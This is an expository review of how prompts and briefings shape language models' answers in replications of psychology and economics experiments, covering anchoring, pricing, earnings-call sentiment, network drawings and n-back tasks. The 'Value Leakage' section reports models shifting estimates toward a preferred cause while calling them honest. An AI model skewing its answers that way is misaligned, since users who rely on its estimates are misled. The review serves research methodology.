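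Other studies suggest that telling a model about anchoring can weaken the effect without removing it. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), models negotiated a price, and the seller tried to influence the buyer with an anchor. When the prompt described this tactic to the buyer, the results for both sides fell between those with an unannounced anchor and those with no anchor. However, learning about an opponent's strategy gives the buyer a practical reason to resist the anchor, which the name of a study does not.

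A sentence that doesn't mention the test's purpose may also affect anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), an instruction to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five test questions and in five of seven models, but the average reduction was small and not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057).

### Sunk costs

People often continue a failing project because they have already invested in it, even though the money is gone whatever they decide. Researchers measure this by describing a project with and without the earlier investment and comparing how many people continue. Bose puts the difference for humans at about 35 percentage points.

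For gpt-oss-120B, the difference was zero in nine of the 12 conditions and at most 1.9 points in the other three. The label had no visible effect, although the sunk-cost fallacy is as well known as framing. Naming a famous experiment therefore does not always produce the expected result.

The task may have been too easy to reveal an effect. In Bose's text, continuing the project has poor prospects and abandoning it is more cost-effective. A model that follows this advice has little reason to continue, with or without an earlier investment. The result would also be zero if the label made the model more careful. If the project's prospects were uncertain, both the investment and the label could more easily affect the model's choice.

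### Minimal groups and refusals

In a minimal-group experiment, the researcher divides people into groups by something trivial, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Participants distribute points among anonymous members of both groups. They tend to give more to their own group, even though they know nothing else about its members. Bose measures favouritism as the points for the model's own group minus the points for the other group, divided by the total. Humans score about 0.35, equivalent to giving 67.5 of 100 points to their own group.

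The model often refused to distribute the points, writing that it was sorry but could not comply. The table shows how often it refused.

| Version | Prompt | No persona | Agreeable | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky groups | Blind | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Klee and Kandinsky groups | Informed | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented groups, by coin toss | Blind | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
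| Invented groups, by coin toss | Informed | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Without a persona, the label increased refusals for the Klee and Kandinsky groups and reduced them for the invented ones. Bose suggests that when the groups were obviously fictional, the label made it clearer that the task was a harmless exercise. Both changes need replication, because each is only slightly more than twice its standard error, even if every answer is treated as independent. The personas had a much larger effect than the label. Both reduced refusals, although their descriptions are nearly opposite, and it is unclear whether any assigned identity would do the same.

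Refusals matter because we can calculate the favouritism index only from the answers that remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would give everything to its own group in 30 of 100 answers and split the points equally in the other 70, whatever the prompt. Its true index is 0.30. Now suppose it refuses 14 times with the blind prompt and 24 times with the informed one. These refusal rates are close to the actual ones for the Klee and Kandinsky groups.

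| Answers lost to refusal | Index, blind prompt | Index, informed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Only those favouring its own group | 16/86 = 0.19 | 6/76 = 0.08 |
| Only equal splits | 30/86 = 0.35 | 30/76 = 0.39 |

The label seems to reduce favouritism by more than half in the first case and to increase it in the second, but only the number of refusals has changed. Collecting more answers would not fix this, because the missing ones would still differ from the rest.

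Bose almost overlooked the refusals. The software initially counted them as unreadable answers because it searched for phrases with straight apostrophes and the model had written curly ones. Other studies that discard unreadable answers may have lost refusals in the same way.

Among the remaining answers to the informed prompt, the index was between 0.215 and 0.248 for the Klee and Kandinsky groups, without a persona or with the agreeable one, compared with 0.35 for humans. These data cannot establish whether the model favours its own group less than people do, because 23.8% of the answers without a persona are missing. If the model had split the points equally in all the missing answers, its index for the full sample could be as low as 0.16. If it had given everything to its own group in those answers, the index could be as high as 0.43.

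## Revealing the design of a study or the use of its results

When Bose's prompt named a famous experiment, gpt-oss-120B sometimes acted out the published result. A prompt can also reveal how a study works or what the researcher will do with the answers, without naming any known effect. In one study of judgement, Gui and Toubia told models about the design of a pricing experiment, and the answers became more like people's. But in another, a model's scores became less trustworthy when Cao and his co-authors told it how they would use them.

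### What a model infers from a price

A pricing experiment should show how purchases change when only the price changes. When a model simulates the customer, other things may change too, because the model fills in the customer's circumstances itself.

Gui and Toubia checked for this by asking GPT-4o-mini to fill in blanks. One prompt gave the current price of a product and left a gap for the price the customer had paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model filled in a higher past price. It also gave higher prices for a competing brand and more days until the product expired. These links make sense in real shops, where food close to its expiry date is often cheap. In an experiment they are a fault, because changing the current price cannot change what a customer paid in the past.

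The researchers then compared the model with people. They took 40 grocery and household products and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. About 1,000 people, recruited to represent the US population, said whether they would buy each product at one randomly drawn price, which gave roughly 90 answers for each product at each price.

People bought less as prices rose, but the model's purchases first increased with the price and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. The filled-in blanks suggest this happened because a low price can imply that food is about to expire, so a higher price can make the product more attractive.

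### Observing a price and setting a price

Gui and Toubia locate the problem in the prompt, not in the model. They define a prompting strategy as a function *s* that turns each question *q* into a prompt. The strategy is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers lead to the same prompt:

*s*(*q*₁) = *s*(*q*₂), although the correct answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ differ.

Any model, however advanced, receives the same input for both questions and so cannot answer both correctly.

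The blind pricing prompt is ambiguous in this sense. It could be read as a question about how likely a customer is to buy when the price *happens to be* $12, or when somebody *sets* it to $12. In the notation of causal inference, these are P(*Y* | *D*) and P(*Y* | do(*D*)), where *Y* is the purchase and *D* is the price. A pack of cola that happens to cost $12 may be in an airport shop, where people expect to pay more. If a researcher puts a $12 label on the pack in an ordinary supermarket, the shop and its customers stay the same. Models learn mostly from text about prices that sellers chose for a reason, so they are likely to answer the first question.

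A simple linear version shows the size of the error. Let *β* be the true effect of the price and *U* everything else that affects the purchase. The slope that appears in the data is

*β* + Cov(*U*, *D*) / Var(*D*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points, but the model also fills in unstated circumstances that raise it by 7 points. The simulated chance of a purchase then falls by only 3 points per dollar. If those circumstances add more than 10 points, simulated purchases rise with the price.

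The argument about ambiguity shows only that a model must get one of the two questions wrong, not which one or by how much. A model could read the blind prompt as the researcher intended. The filled-in blanks and the strange demand curve are the evidence that GPT-4o-mini did not read it that way.

### More detail as a remedy

A researcher could try specifying the circumstances so that the model doesn't invent them. When Gui and Toubia gave the simulated customers an age, an income and other demographic details, the demand curve improved but was still wrong. They then fixed the price of a rival cola at $8.26. The customers now bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't know the rival's price, but including it in the prompt had made it the deciding factor.

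In another test, the researchers compared the model with a separate group of people and added personal details in steps. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's purchase probability and the share of people who bought, across all products and prices. With 14 demographic details, the error was 0.225. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097, but adding more psychological scores raised it again, to 0.193 with all 30 details. The spending score therefore made the model much more accurate without any disclosure, but the researchers could tell that it was the right detail to add only because they had human answers to compare with.

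Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, found similar drift in newer models, including Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They created simulated users with a given age and sex, exposed each one to two versions of a treatment, and then asked about traits that the treatment should not affect, such as race or citizenship. In one experiment, the treatment was a chatbot that spoke either well or badly of a book.

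The measure of drift was the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of answer shares. If 60% of simulated users called themselves Democrats after one version and 40% after the other, and the rest all chose the same alternative, the distance would be 0.2. Chance alone keeps the measure above zero in small samples, and a chatbot's opinion of a book might slightly shift some traits in real people too, such as political ideology. But it would not change a real person's race, and the distances were substantial in most models.

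Adding details had mixed results here as well. In the survey experiment, specifying region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift in several models, but adding answers to questions closely related to the treatment later reduced it. In the chatbot experiments, adding details made little difference for GPT-OSS-20B.

### The gain from revealing the design

Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model that the price is random. Their informed prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error by about a quarter, from 0.532 to 0.397. The error also fell by between 1% and more than 60% in every other OpenAI model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1.

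The blind model did worse than always predicting a 50% chance of purchase, which can never be wrong by more than 50 percentage points. The informed model was still wrong by about 40 percentage points on average.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, helped much more. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. They used either the blind or the informed prompt at each stage. In a second version, they added 10,000 Amazon purchases to the training data. These records leave out cases where a customer decided not to buy, so they are misleading about demand.

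| Training data and prompt | Error, blind test prompt | Error, informed test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blind | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, informed | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blind | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, informed | 0.145 | 0.120 |

With survey data alone, using the informed prompt at both stages reduced the error from 0.134 to 0.113. Adding the Amazon data made the results much worse only when both prompts were blind. Gui and Toubia conclude that information about the experiment helps the model separate useful data from irrelevant data. However, the effect may have come from the prompt's wording rather than its meaning. The Amazon examples began with the same instruction as the blind prompt, which told the model that it was a customer, so only the informed prompt had no association with Amazon, and a meaningless tag on the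 survey data might have worked too.

The informed prompt's change of role, from customer to expert, is a larger problem. A customer reports a decision, whereas an expert predicting what customers do can draw on general knowledge, such as the rule that people buy less when prices rise. This alone could correct a demand curve with the wrong shape. The informed prompt also states the range of prices, which runs from zero to twice the regular price, so its midpoint is the regular price. Because these changes were made together, we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from disclosing the randomisation.

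Two more prompts would separate the effect of the role from the effect of the disclosure. One would tell a customer that the price is random, and the other would ask an expert for a prediction without mentioning the design. If the expert predicted equally well without being told the design, the case for disclosing it would be much weaker.

The human participants may not have been completely blind either. Each judged 40 products in a row, some free and some at double the usual price, and could easily have guessed that the prices were arbitrary. The model saw one product and one price in each conversation, so telling it that the prices were random may have given it information that many participants had worked out for themselves.

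### Whether people also fill in the gaps

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, accept that models fill in missing facts but deny that only models do this. In one of their simulations, an employer chooses between two dishwashers who differ in experience and in the wage they ask for. Some employers face a minimum wage of $15 an hour. Across 43 models, the minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by $1.31. When the prompt also gave $12 as the typical wage, the increase was $1.98.

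Without that figure, the models may have guessed the typical wage from the applicants' requests, which the minimum wage had pushed up. Horton and his co-authors think a human manager would probably do the same, though they did not test this with people. In their view, the experiment correctly measures the effect of the minimum wage on an employer who doesn't know the going rate, but leaves open whether the result applies to employers who do.

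Their reply works only for facts that a participant would also have to guess. A person who reads about an unfamiliar shop may well take a high price as a sign of an expensive neighbourhood. Participants may also misremember what they last paid for coffee, but their income and race stay the same when the experimenter changes the price. A pricing prompt can lead a model to infer both facts about the shop and facts about the participant, but only the inferences about the participant clearly separate the model from people.

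### A sentiment score with a stated use

Cao and his co-authors asked GPT-4o-mini to score the business sentiment in earnings calls, with and without the sentence about predicting stock returns. The rest of the prompt, including the model's role, stayed the same, so this comparison is much cleaner than the one between a customer and an expert.

The data cover the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, from January 2022 to December 2024. Each month, Cao and colleagues ranked the companies by score and subtracted the average return of the lowest fifth from that of the highest fifth. A larger gap means the scores predicted returns better.

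| Period | Blind prompt | Informed prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | 1.069% a month | 1.552% a month | 0.483 |
| From October 2023 | 2.239% a month | 2.269% a month | 0.030 |

The extra sentence gave an advantage only for the period before 1 October 2023, the date GPT-4o-mini's knowledge ends. If the study had ended in September 2023, the sentence would have looked like an improvement.

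### The knowledge cutoff as a test

The sentence could plausibly improve the predictions in two ways. It might direct the model to the parts of the transcript that matter most to investors, or it might lead the model to use what it had learned in training about how the company later fared. Both would improve predictions for the months before the cutoff. For later months, a better reading of the transcript should still help, but the model cannot have learned the outcome in training. Comparing predictions for months before and after the cutoff therefore separates the two explanations without access to the model's internals.

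The relevant comparison is between the prompts within each period. Both sets of scores predicted returns better after the cutoff than before it, perhaps because the market was different. A researcher who looked only at the informed scores would therefore have missed the problem.

A regression that used the blind score and the difference between the two scores as separate predictors of returns gave the same result. The coefficient on the blind score was almost identical in the two periods, at 1.279 and 1.273. The coefficient on the difference was 0.682 before the cutoff (standard error 0.299) and zero after it (standard error 0.138). This change is only just significant (*p* = 0.046), which is not surprising with 21 months in one period and 15 in the other.

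The pattern also appeared in other tests. When the researchers made each forecast using only earlier data, the accuracy of the informed scores fell relative to the blind ones after the cutoff. In a separate task, the model rated how much competition a company faced. Telling it that the rating would be used to predict earnings made the ratings more predictive only before the cutoff. In the April 2026 version of the paper, Cao and colleagues report similar findings for Gemini 2.5, whose knowledge ends in January 2025. This makes it less likely that a change in the stock market in late 2023 caused the original result.

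The most direct evidence is a single case, in which Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to score First Republic Bank for April 2023. With the blind prompt, the model kept to the transcript and gave a mildly positive score of 0.3. With the informed prompt, it gave −0.55, and its written reasoning referred to the bank's seizure and failure on 1 May, which no analyst could have known about in April.

The question is also ambiguous, because the prompt refers to the company's business sentiment "for the month", not to the tone of the transcript. For a bank days away from failure, −0.55 may be the better description of that month. In Gui and Toubia's terms, the blind prompt could be read as either question, and the added sentence moved the model towards the one the researchers did not want to ask.

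### Indirect hints and instructions to ignore them

Cao and his co-authors describe the change as a shift from sensor to solver. Let *x* be the transcript, *θ* the sentiment the researcher wants to measure and *y* the stock return. A sensor reports the best estimate of the sentiment from the text, *s* = E[*θ* | *x*]. A solver trades some accuracy about *θ* for a score that varies more closely with *y*. The researchers attribute the change to training that rewards models for answers suited to the user's purpose. They did not test this explanation, but their results do not depend on it.

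Leaving out the sentence that states a test's purpose may not be enough to keep a model blind. In one test, the researchers preceded the blind prompt with a short exchange in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns and the model answered cautiously. Nothing connected this exchange with the scoring task. The coefficient on the resulting change in the scores was 0.709 before the cutoff, about the same as when the prompt stated the purpose. A researcher who discusses a study with a model and then runs the test in the same conversation could therefore get informed answers to a blind prompt.

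Instructions did not fully reverse the effect either. Telling the model to minimise its reliance on anything that happened after the period in question reduced the bias by about 45%.

### Estimates that decide a donation

A stated use can also distort an answer when there is no outcome to remember. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for quantities that hardly anyone has looked up, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. They asked for the most accurate estimate possible. They also told the model that the user had bet a friend, and that the money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In a second prompt, they reversed the rule.

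The number of spots is the same under both rules, but most models gave different estimates under each, tending towards the side that helped the good cause. In one example, an estimate below a threshold of 40 million would help. Claude Opus 4.6's summarised reasoning started at 54 million and moved through 52.6, 48 and 41 million to a final answer of 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest. A Qwen model wrote openly that it should aim for a number on the good side.

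This experiment compares two stated uses with each other, not a stated use with none. This makes it good at detecting bias, because both prompts contain the same amount of information and differ only in which answer is convenient. It also shows that the distortion is not limited to finance or to remembered facts. The smaller shifts in OpenAI's models do not necessarily mean that these models judge more neutrally, since they may just have weaker preferences about where the money goes.

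### When disclosure clarifies and when it contaminates

A model needs to know a disclosed fact if the correct answer would be different were the fact false. For example, a model predicting a purchase needs to know that the price is random, because the best prediction would change if a shop had chosen the price for its own reasons. But the tone of an earnings call does not depend on whether anyone later runs a regression, and the number of spots on a giraffe does not depend on a bet. If mentioning the regression, the bet or a similar fact changes the model's answer, the model has either made an error or answered a different question.

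A disclosure that passes this check can still distort the model's answers. According to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a model may miss what the treatment is supposed to change if researchers hide the design, but it may give too much weight to artificial features of the study if they reveal it. The paper therefore recommends correcting the model's answers with human data. In its analysis of experiments from the website Upworthy, a model's uncorrected answers showed only 39% of the effect found in people, and the correction closed the gap. The paper adds that only new human data can confirm that the correction still works for a new kind of treatment.

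The cutoff test also gives some support to Gui and Toubia's result. They recorded the regular prices for their survey around April 2024, about six months after GPT-4o-mini's knowledge cutoff. Without fine-tuning, the model could not have improved with the informed prompt by recalling the human answers to that survey. The improvement could still reflect textbook knowledge of how demand responds to price.

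### From shopping and finance to perception and intuition

The problem with the blind pricing prompt should be smaller for a visual illusion. An image of two lines leaves the model few details to fill in, and swapping the arrowheads does not suggest a different income or neighbourhood. "Which is longer?" is still ambiguous in Gui and Toubia's sense, but the researcher can fix this without revealing the study, by wording the question more precisely.

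Stories about decisions are closer to the pricing experiment. In a sunk-cost task, a large earlier investment may suggest that competent people believed in the project, so a model that continues it may be drawing a sensible conclusion. Research on culture has the same weakness. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a study that simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and American participants in English. Any difference between the groups could come from the language of the prompt. Testing both identities in both languages would fix this.

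Gui and Toubia's goal also differed from that of many psychological studies of models. A company planning its prices needs an accurate forecast of human behaviour, whether or not the model "feels" the pull of a low price. A researcher testing whether a model is susceptible to an illusion wants to know about the model itself. Some models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in Chen's experiment, can predict people's errors without making them. Telling such a model to act as an expert on human behaviour could make its answers look far more human without changing how it handles the picture.

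The finance study points to a similar mistake. For classic experiments, the published human results take the place of the later stock returns, and a model that is told the purpose of a test may use them. Researchers could adapt the cutoff test by giving blind and informed prompts for experiments published before and after the model's cutoff. If the informed prompt brought the answers closer to people's only for the older experiments, remembered results would be the likely cause. The newer experiments would need surprising outcomes, because a model can predict the result of another anchoring or framing experiment without having read about it.

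## Giving a model the briefing that human participants received

A researcher can follow Ivanova's rule of equal conditions by giving the model the same instructions, definitions and practice examples that the human participants received. But if groups of participants received different briefings, the researcher must choose which group to compare the model with.

### Stress in drawings of a network

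A network consists of objects and the connections between them, such as people and their friendships. Drawings usually show the objects as dots and the connections as lines, and there are many ways to draw the same network. Mooney, Purchase and colleagues (2024), in *The Perception of Stress in Graph Drawings*, tested whether people can tell which of two drawings of a network has lower "stress".

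Stress measures how poorly the distances on the page match the distances in the network, which are counted in steps along the lines. Suppose Amy knows Ben and Ben knows Cleo, but Amy doesn't know Cleo. Amy and Cleo are two steps apart, so a drawing that places them closer together than Amy and Ben has higher stress. The study used this formula, with sums over all pairs of dots:

stress = √( Σ(*x*ᵢⱼ − *d*ᵢⱼ)² / Σ*x*ᵢⱼ² )

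Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the distance on the page between dots *i* and *j*. The values *d*ᵢⱼ are the best-fitting distances that never get shorter as the number of steps grows. A stress of zero means the distances on the page follow this order. Nobody can calculate the stress by looking at a drawing of 50 dots, so the researchers asked participants to rely on their immediate impression.

All participants read an illustrated explanation of networks and stress. The 75 trained novices then judged nine practice pairs and learned after each answer whether it was right. The 30 untrained novices judged the same nine pairs without feedback, and eight experts in network drawing skipped the practice. In the main test, participants could answer that the left drawing had lower stress, the right one did, or the two were the same, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The untrained novices were right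 68% of the time, the trained novices 75% and the experts 78%.

Feedback made a significant difference (*p* = 0.009), but the trained novices and the experts did not differ reliably (*p* = 0.361). Selection may explain a small part of the trained group's advantage, because the researchers excluded the few people who got more than half of the practice pairs wrong.

### Three briefings for three models

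Miller, Wallinger and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5. They made new drawings with the same procedure, in case the originals were in the models' training data. Each model judged 216 pairs with each briefing, always in a new conversation.

The trained briefing contained an introduction to the study, the illustrated definitions and the nine practice pairs. The untrained briefing left out the practice pairs. Both stated the study's aim, to find out how well people can see differences between drawings of networks, so both were informed prompts. The human participants had also read about the aims, which is unusual among comparisons of this kind. The expert briefing told the model that it was an expert in network visualisation and would have to compare the stress of two networks,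 but left out the aim and the definitions.

| Briefing | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.0% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 78.2% |
| Trained | 75.3% | 77.3% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
| Expert | 77.2% | 69.9% | 67.6% | 54.2% |

(The human averages differ slightly from those in the original paper.)

With the untrained briefing, all three models did significantly better than the matching group of people. With the trained briefing, only Gemini did. With the expert briefing, all three did worse than the experts.

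Miller and colleagues say in summary that models given the trained group's briefing perform about as well as human experts. This is accurate, but it compares models that received the trained group's briefing with the experts' score, not the trained group's. The next table shows GPT-4o's lead over each human group in percentage points, which is negative where the people did better.

| GPT-4o's briefing | Compared with untrained people | Compared with trained people | Compared with experts |
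|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | −0.8 | −2.7 |
| Trained | 10.3 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Expert | 2.9 | −5.4 | −7.3 |

The same model can therefore appear 10 points better than people or 7 points worse on the same task. Even in the matched pairs alone, it leads by 7.5 points with one briefing and trails by 7.3 with another.

### Remaining differences between the briefings

People and models benefited from different parts of the briefing. Feedback on the practice pairs raised people's accuracy by about 8 points. Adding the practice pairs to the models' prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.8 points and Qwen's by 0.5, and did not raise Gemini's. With 216 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 3 points.

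One reason may be that the people and the models practised differently. The people answered first and then received feedback, so they could notice a mistake and change their strategy. The models received all nine pairs with the correct answers supplied. Miller and colleagues did this because a model does not remember earlier conversations, but they could have let each model practise with feedback and then placed a record of that practice before every test pair.

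The untrained briefings didn't match exactly either, because the people in this group judged the nine practice pairs, while the models never saw them.

The comparison with experts is the least secure. Miller and colleagues gave the models no definition of stress because, they write, the human experts received only a two-sentence instruction. But according to Mooney and colleagues, the experts read the same written explanation as the novices. If that is right, the models given the expert briefing lacked an explanation that every human participant had.

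It would also mean that nobody has measured how much the explanation helps people. The models scored 5 to 24 points higher with the untrained briefing than with the expert one, but the untrained briefing both added the definitions and the aim and removed the expert role. Without a definition, the models may have relied on the everyday meaning of "stress", as Miller and colleagues suggest. To find out whether the explanation matters more to models than to people, researchers would have to test both groups with and without it.

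Some sentences in a human briefing have no equivalent for a model. The trained briefing warned GPT-4o that it could not go on to the paid experiment unless it passed the practice test. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) prints the instructions for several memory tasks, including a warning that one task ends after three wrong answers. Such warnings may make a person try harder, but a model has no payment to lose.

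Equal pairs, where "same" is the right answer, also made up a larger share of GPT-4o's test (about a sixth) than of the people's (a ninth). This lowered GPT-4o's average, because with the trained briefing it got only 31% of these pairs right, compared with 46% for people. If every level of difference had counted equally, as it did for people, GPT-4o would have scored about 81% with this briefing instead of 77.3%, adding about 4 points to its 2-point lead over trained people.

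Qwen had the opposite problem with the expert briefing. It judged 72% of the equal pairs correctly but only 25% of the pairs with the smallest difference in stress, which is worse than guessing. It apparently answered "same" too often, so its 54.2% does not necessarily mean it could not see the differences.

### A prompt written for the models

Miller and colleagues also wrote a prompt that deliberately differed from the human briefings. They told the models to compare, in order of priority, how evenly the dots were spread, how uniform the lines were in length and how many lines crossed, and they included the solved practice pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy was 78.7%, Gemini's 82.9% and Qwen's 78.7%, at most 1.4 points higher than with the trained briefing.

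Overall, these scores did not differ significantly from the human experts' 77.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini were about 10 points more accurate than the experts on the pairs that differed in stress, but GPT-4o was significantly less accurate than the experts on the equal pairs.

The criteria in this prompt are useful shortcuts. Choosing the drawing with more evenly spread dots gives the right answer for 84% of the models' pairs, and combining this with line length gives the right answer for all of them. Many human participants reported using similar cues, but they had to find them on their own. A model that beats people with this prompt has shown that it can apply a good method, but not that it can find one after reading a definition.

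The models' explanations are poor evidence of how they used a briefing. When the prompt defined stress, the models often mentioned path lengths and distances, although they could not run code and probably calculated neither. When they were given the expert briefing, the visual features they mentioned matched the drawings only slightly more often than chance. Miller and colleagues conclude that the models tend to repeat phrases from the prompt even when those phrases play no part in the decision.

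### Understanding the task

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it is doing a different task. The N-back test of working memory shows how to distinguish the two explanations. The participant sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter *N* steps earlier. People do worse as *N* increases. An earlier study led by Dongyu Gong found a similar decline in GPT-3.5 and concluded that the model had a memory limit of about three items, close to the human limit.

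Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, questioned this conclusion. They asked models to name the earlier letter as well as say whether it matched, which reveals the rule a model is following. In the 2-back task, Qwen 1.5 14B nearly always named the letter one step back, so it was performing the 1-back task almost perfectly. We would say a person who did this had misunderstood the instructions.

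Gemma 2 27B usually began with the right rule and drifted towards 1-back about halfway through the sequence. When the researchers inserted 1-back answers into its earlier responses, it followed the wrong rule more often, so its own mistakes probably made the drift worse. Llama 3.1 70B kept to the right rule.

These models had received instructions and a solved sequence of 24 letters. In another version, Hu and Lewis copied the practice rounds of human studies more closely. The model worked through four-letter sequences with feedback, and the test began once it got two in a row right. The table shows how often each model named the correct earlier letter.

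| Model | 2-back, solved sequence | 2-back, practice | 3-back, solved sequence | 3-back, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9% | Never passed | 8% | Never passed |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57% | 61% | 36% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 99% | 93% | 62% |

The procedure closest to the human one was therefore not the best way to explain the task to a model. It can lower a capable model's score by about a third, as it did when Llama fell from 93% to 62%. The practice sequences were much shorter than the solved one, so the length of the examples may matter more than the feedback.

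Llama did better when the researchers gave it solved sequences of increasing difficulty. On the 10-back task, its accuracy in naming the letter rose from 57% to 72%. Few human studies would provide ten worked examples, but a researcher who wants to know what a model can do may need to give it more guidance than human participants receive.

More recent work suggests that misunderstanding explains only part of the decline. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave 15 models an instruction and three solved sequences for each of six values of *N*. The instructed rule fitted the model's answers best in 76 of the 90 combinations of model and *N*, and all 14 exceptions came from small models at *N* = 4 or more. Even so, median sensitivity (where 0 is chance) fell steeply, from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back.

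Gong also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. At 2-back, it almost perfectly distinguished true matches from letters repeated at the wrong distance, while the models' own answers barely did. The models' internal activity therefore contained the information they needed, but they used little of it. However, Gong filled in the correct answers to all earlier letters, which prevents the drift that Hu and Lewis observed, so the test shows how models perform when all the previous answers are correct.

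Without this help, models can follow the wrong rule. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, tested two Qwen2.5 models on a version of the n-back task in which an X moves around a grid, shown as either text or an image. They compared the models' answers with those each rule would produce. The answers fitted 1-back best, whether the instruction asked for 1-back, 2-back or 3-back. The prompts contained a brief instruction, while Gong's also included solved sequences, which may explain some of the difference.

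Misunderstanding is also a problem for experiments that compare blind and informed prompts. If a model has misread a blind prompt, adding the name "2-back" could improve its score by making the rule clearer, even if knowing that it is in a psychology experiment has no effect. Researchers can check for this by scoring the answers under several possible rules, as Hu and Lewis did, before and after adding the name.

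### People given the prompts that models receive

Researchers can also match the conditions by giving people the bare prompts they normally give to models. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), people and models labelled sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" with X or Y. The label might depend on whether the sentence mentions an animal or on whether it mentions an outdoor place. People saw the same text as the models, with very little extra information beforehand, and each person completed only one prompt.

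When the instruction stated the rule, people made no errors on five of the six tasks, and the best models came close. When the researchers blanked out the rule and gave only two examples, people and many models scored about 50%, as they should, because the examples fitted two rules. The exception was a task about negation, which people still got completely right, apparently because they found the word "not" an obvious thing to look for.

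In another test, participants received no rule but learned the correct answer after each of up to 20 examples. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, significantly outperformed the people. With a clear instruction, people were slightly ahead, so here too the result depended on the briefing.

Earlier research had found that models did well at a task even when the instruction was irrelevant or misleading. Researchers took this as a sign that models did not read instructions as people do, but nobody had given people the same prompts. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that people would respond differently.

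The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a passage. In one example, the passage explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the sentence says that a female rabbit is called a buck, so the correct answer is no. A misleading prompt instead asks whether the two texts share many similar words, to which the answer is yes. An irrelevant prompt puts an unrelated remark between the texts.

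The researchers collected 597 responses and excluded 93 participants who had answered too quickly. People mostly ignored irrelevant remarks and judged whether the sentence followed, as the models did. For a remark about Middle English, people scored 0.79 and the four models scored between 0.67 and 0.83. The models' apparent failure to read instructions was a sensible guess that people also make.

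When the instructions were misleading, people obeyed them, but most models often still judged whether one sentence followed from the other. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though inconsistently. When asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, people answered that question, while GPT-4 answered as if it had been asked whether one followed from the other.

The models in both studies are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The human results are still useful because they contradict what researchers expected of people. Ullman made a similar assumption when he gave people a perfect score on his illusion pictures without testing them.

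### Removing the instructions

Giving a model the same briefing as human participants achieves little if its answers hardly depend on the briefing. Researchers have tested whether they do, using models trained to predict people's choices. The best known is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Given the task instructions and a record of what one participant saw and did, Centaur predicts that participant's next choice.

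In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) changed this input for four tasks by removing the instructions, removing everything except the choices, or replacing the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical patterns in the answers.

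Their results also show that the instructions matter, since Centaur did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original text. The command to output J is also a doubtful test of understanding, because the record that follows it shows that the participant sometimes pressed other keys. Ignoring the command is therefore reasonable for a system trained to predict what that participant did.

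Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed the parts of the input step by step, using eight smaller models trained on the same data and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's predictive ability survived:

*R* = (ln *k* − *L*(altered)) / (ln *k* − *L*(original))

Here *k* is the number of options and *L* is the average prediction error, which equals ln *k* for pure guessing. *R* is 1 if removing the instructions doesn't raise the error, and 0 if the model does no better than chance without them. With two options, ln *k* is 0.693. If removing the instructions raises the error from 0.500 to 0.530 (invented figures), *R* is (0.693 − 0.530)/(0.693 − 0.500), or 0.84.

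| Input | *R* |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Details of stimuli and feedback also masked | −0.12 |
| Only past choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

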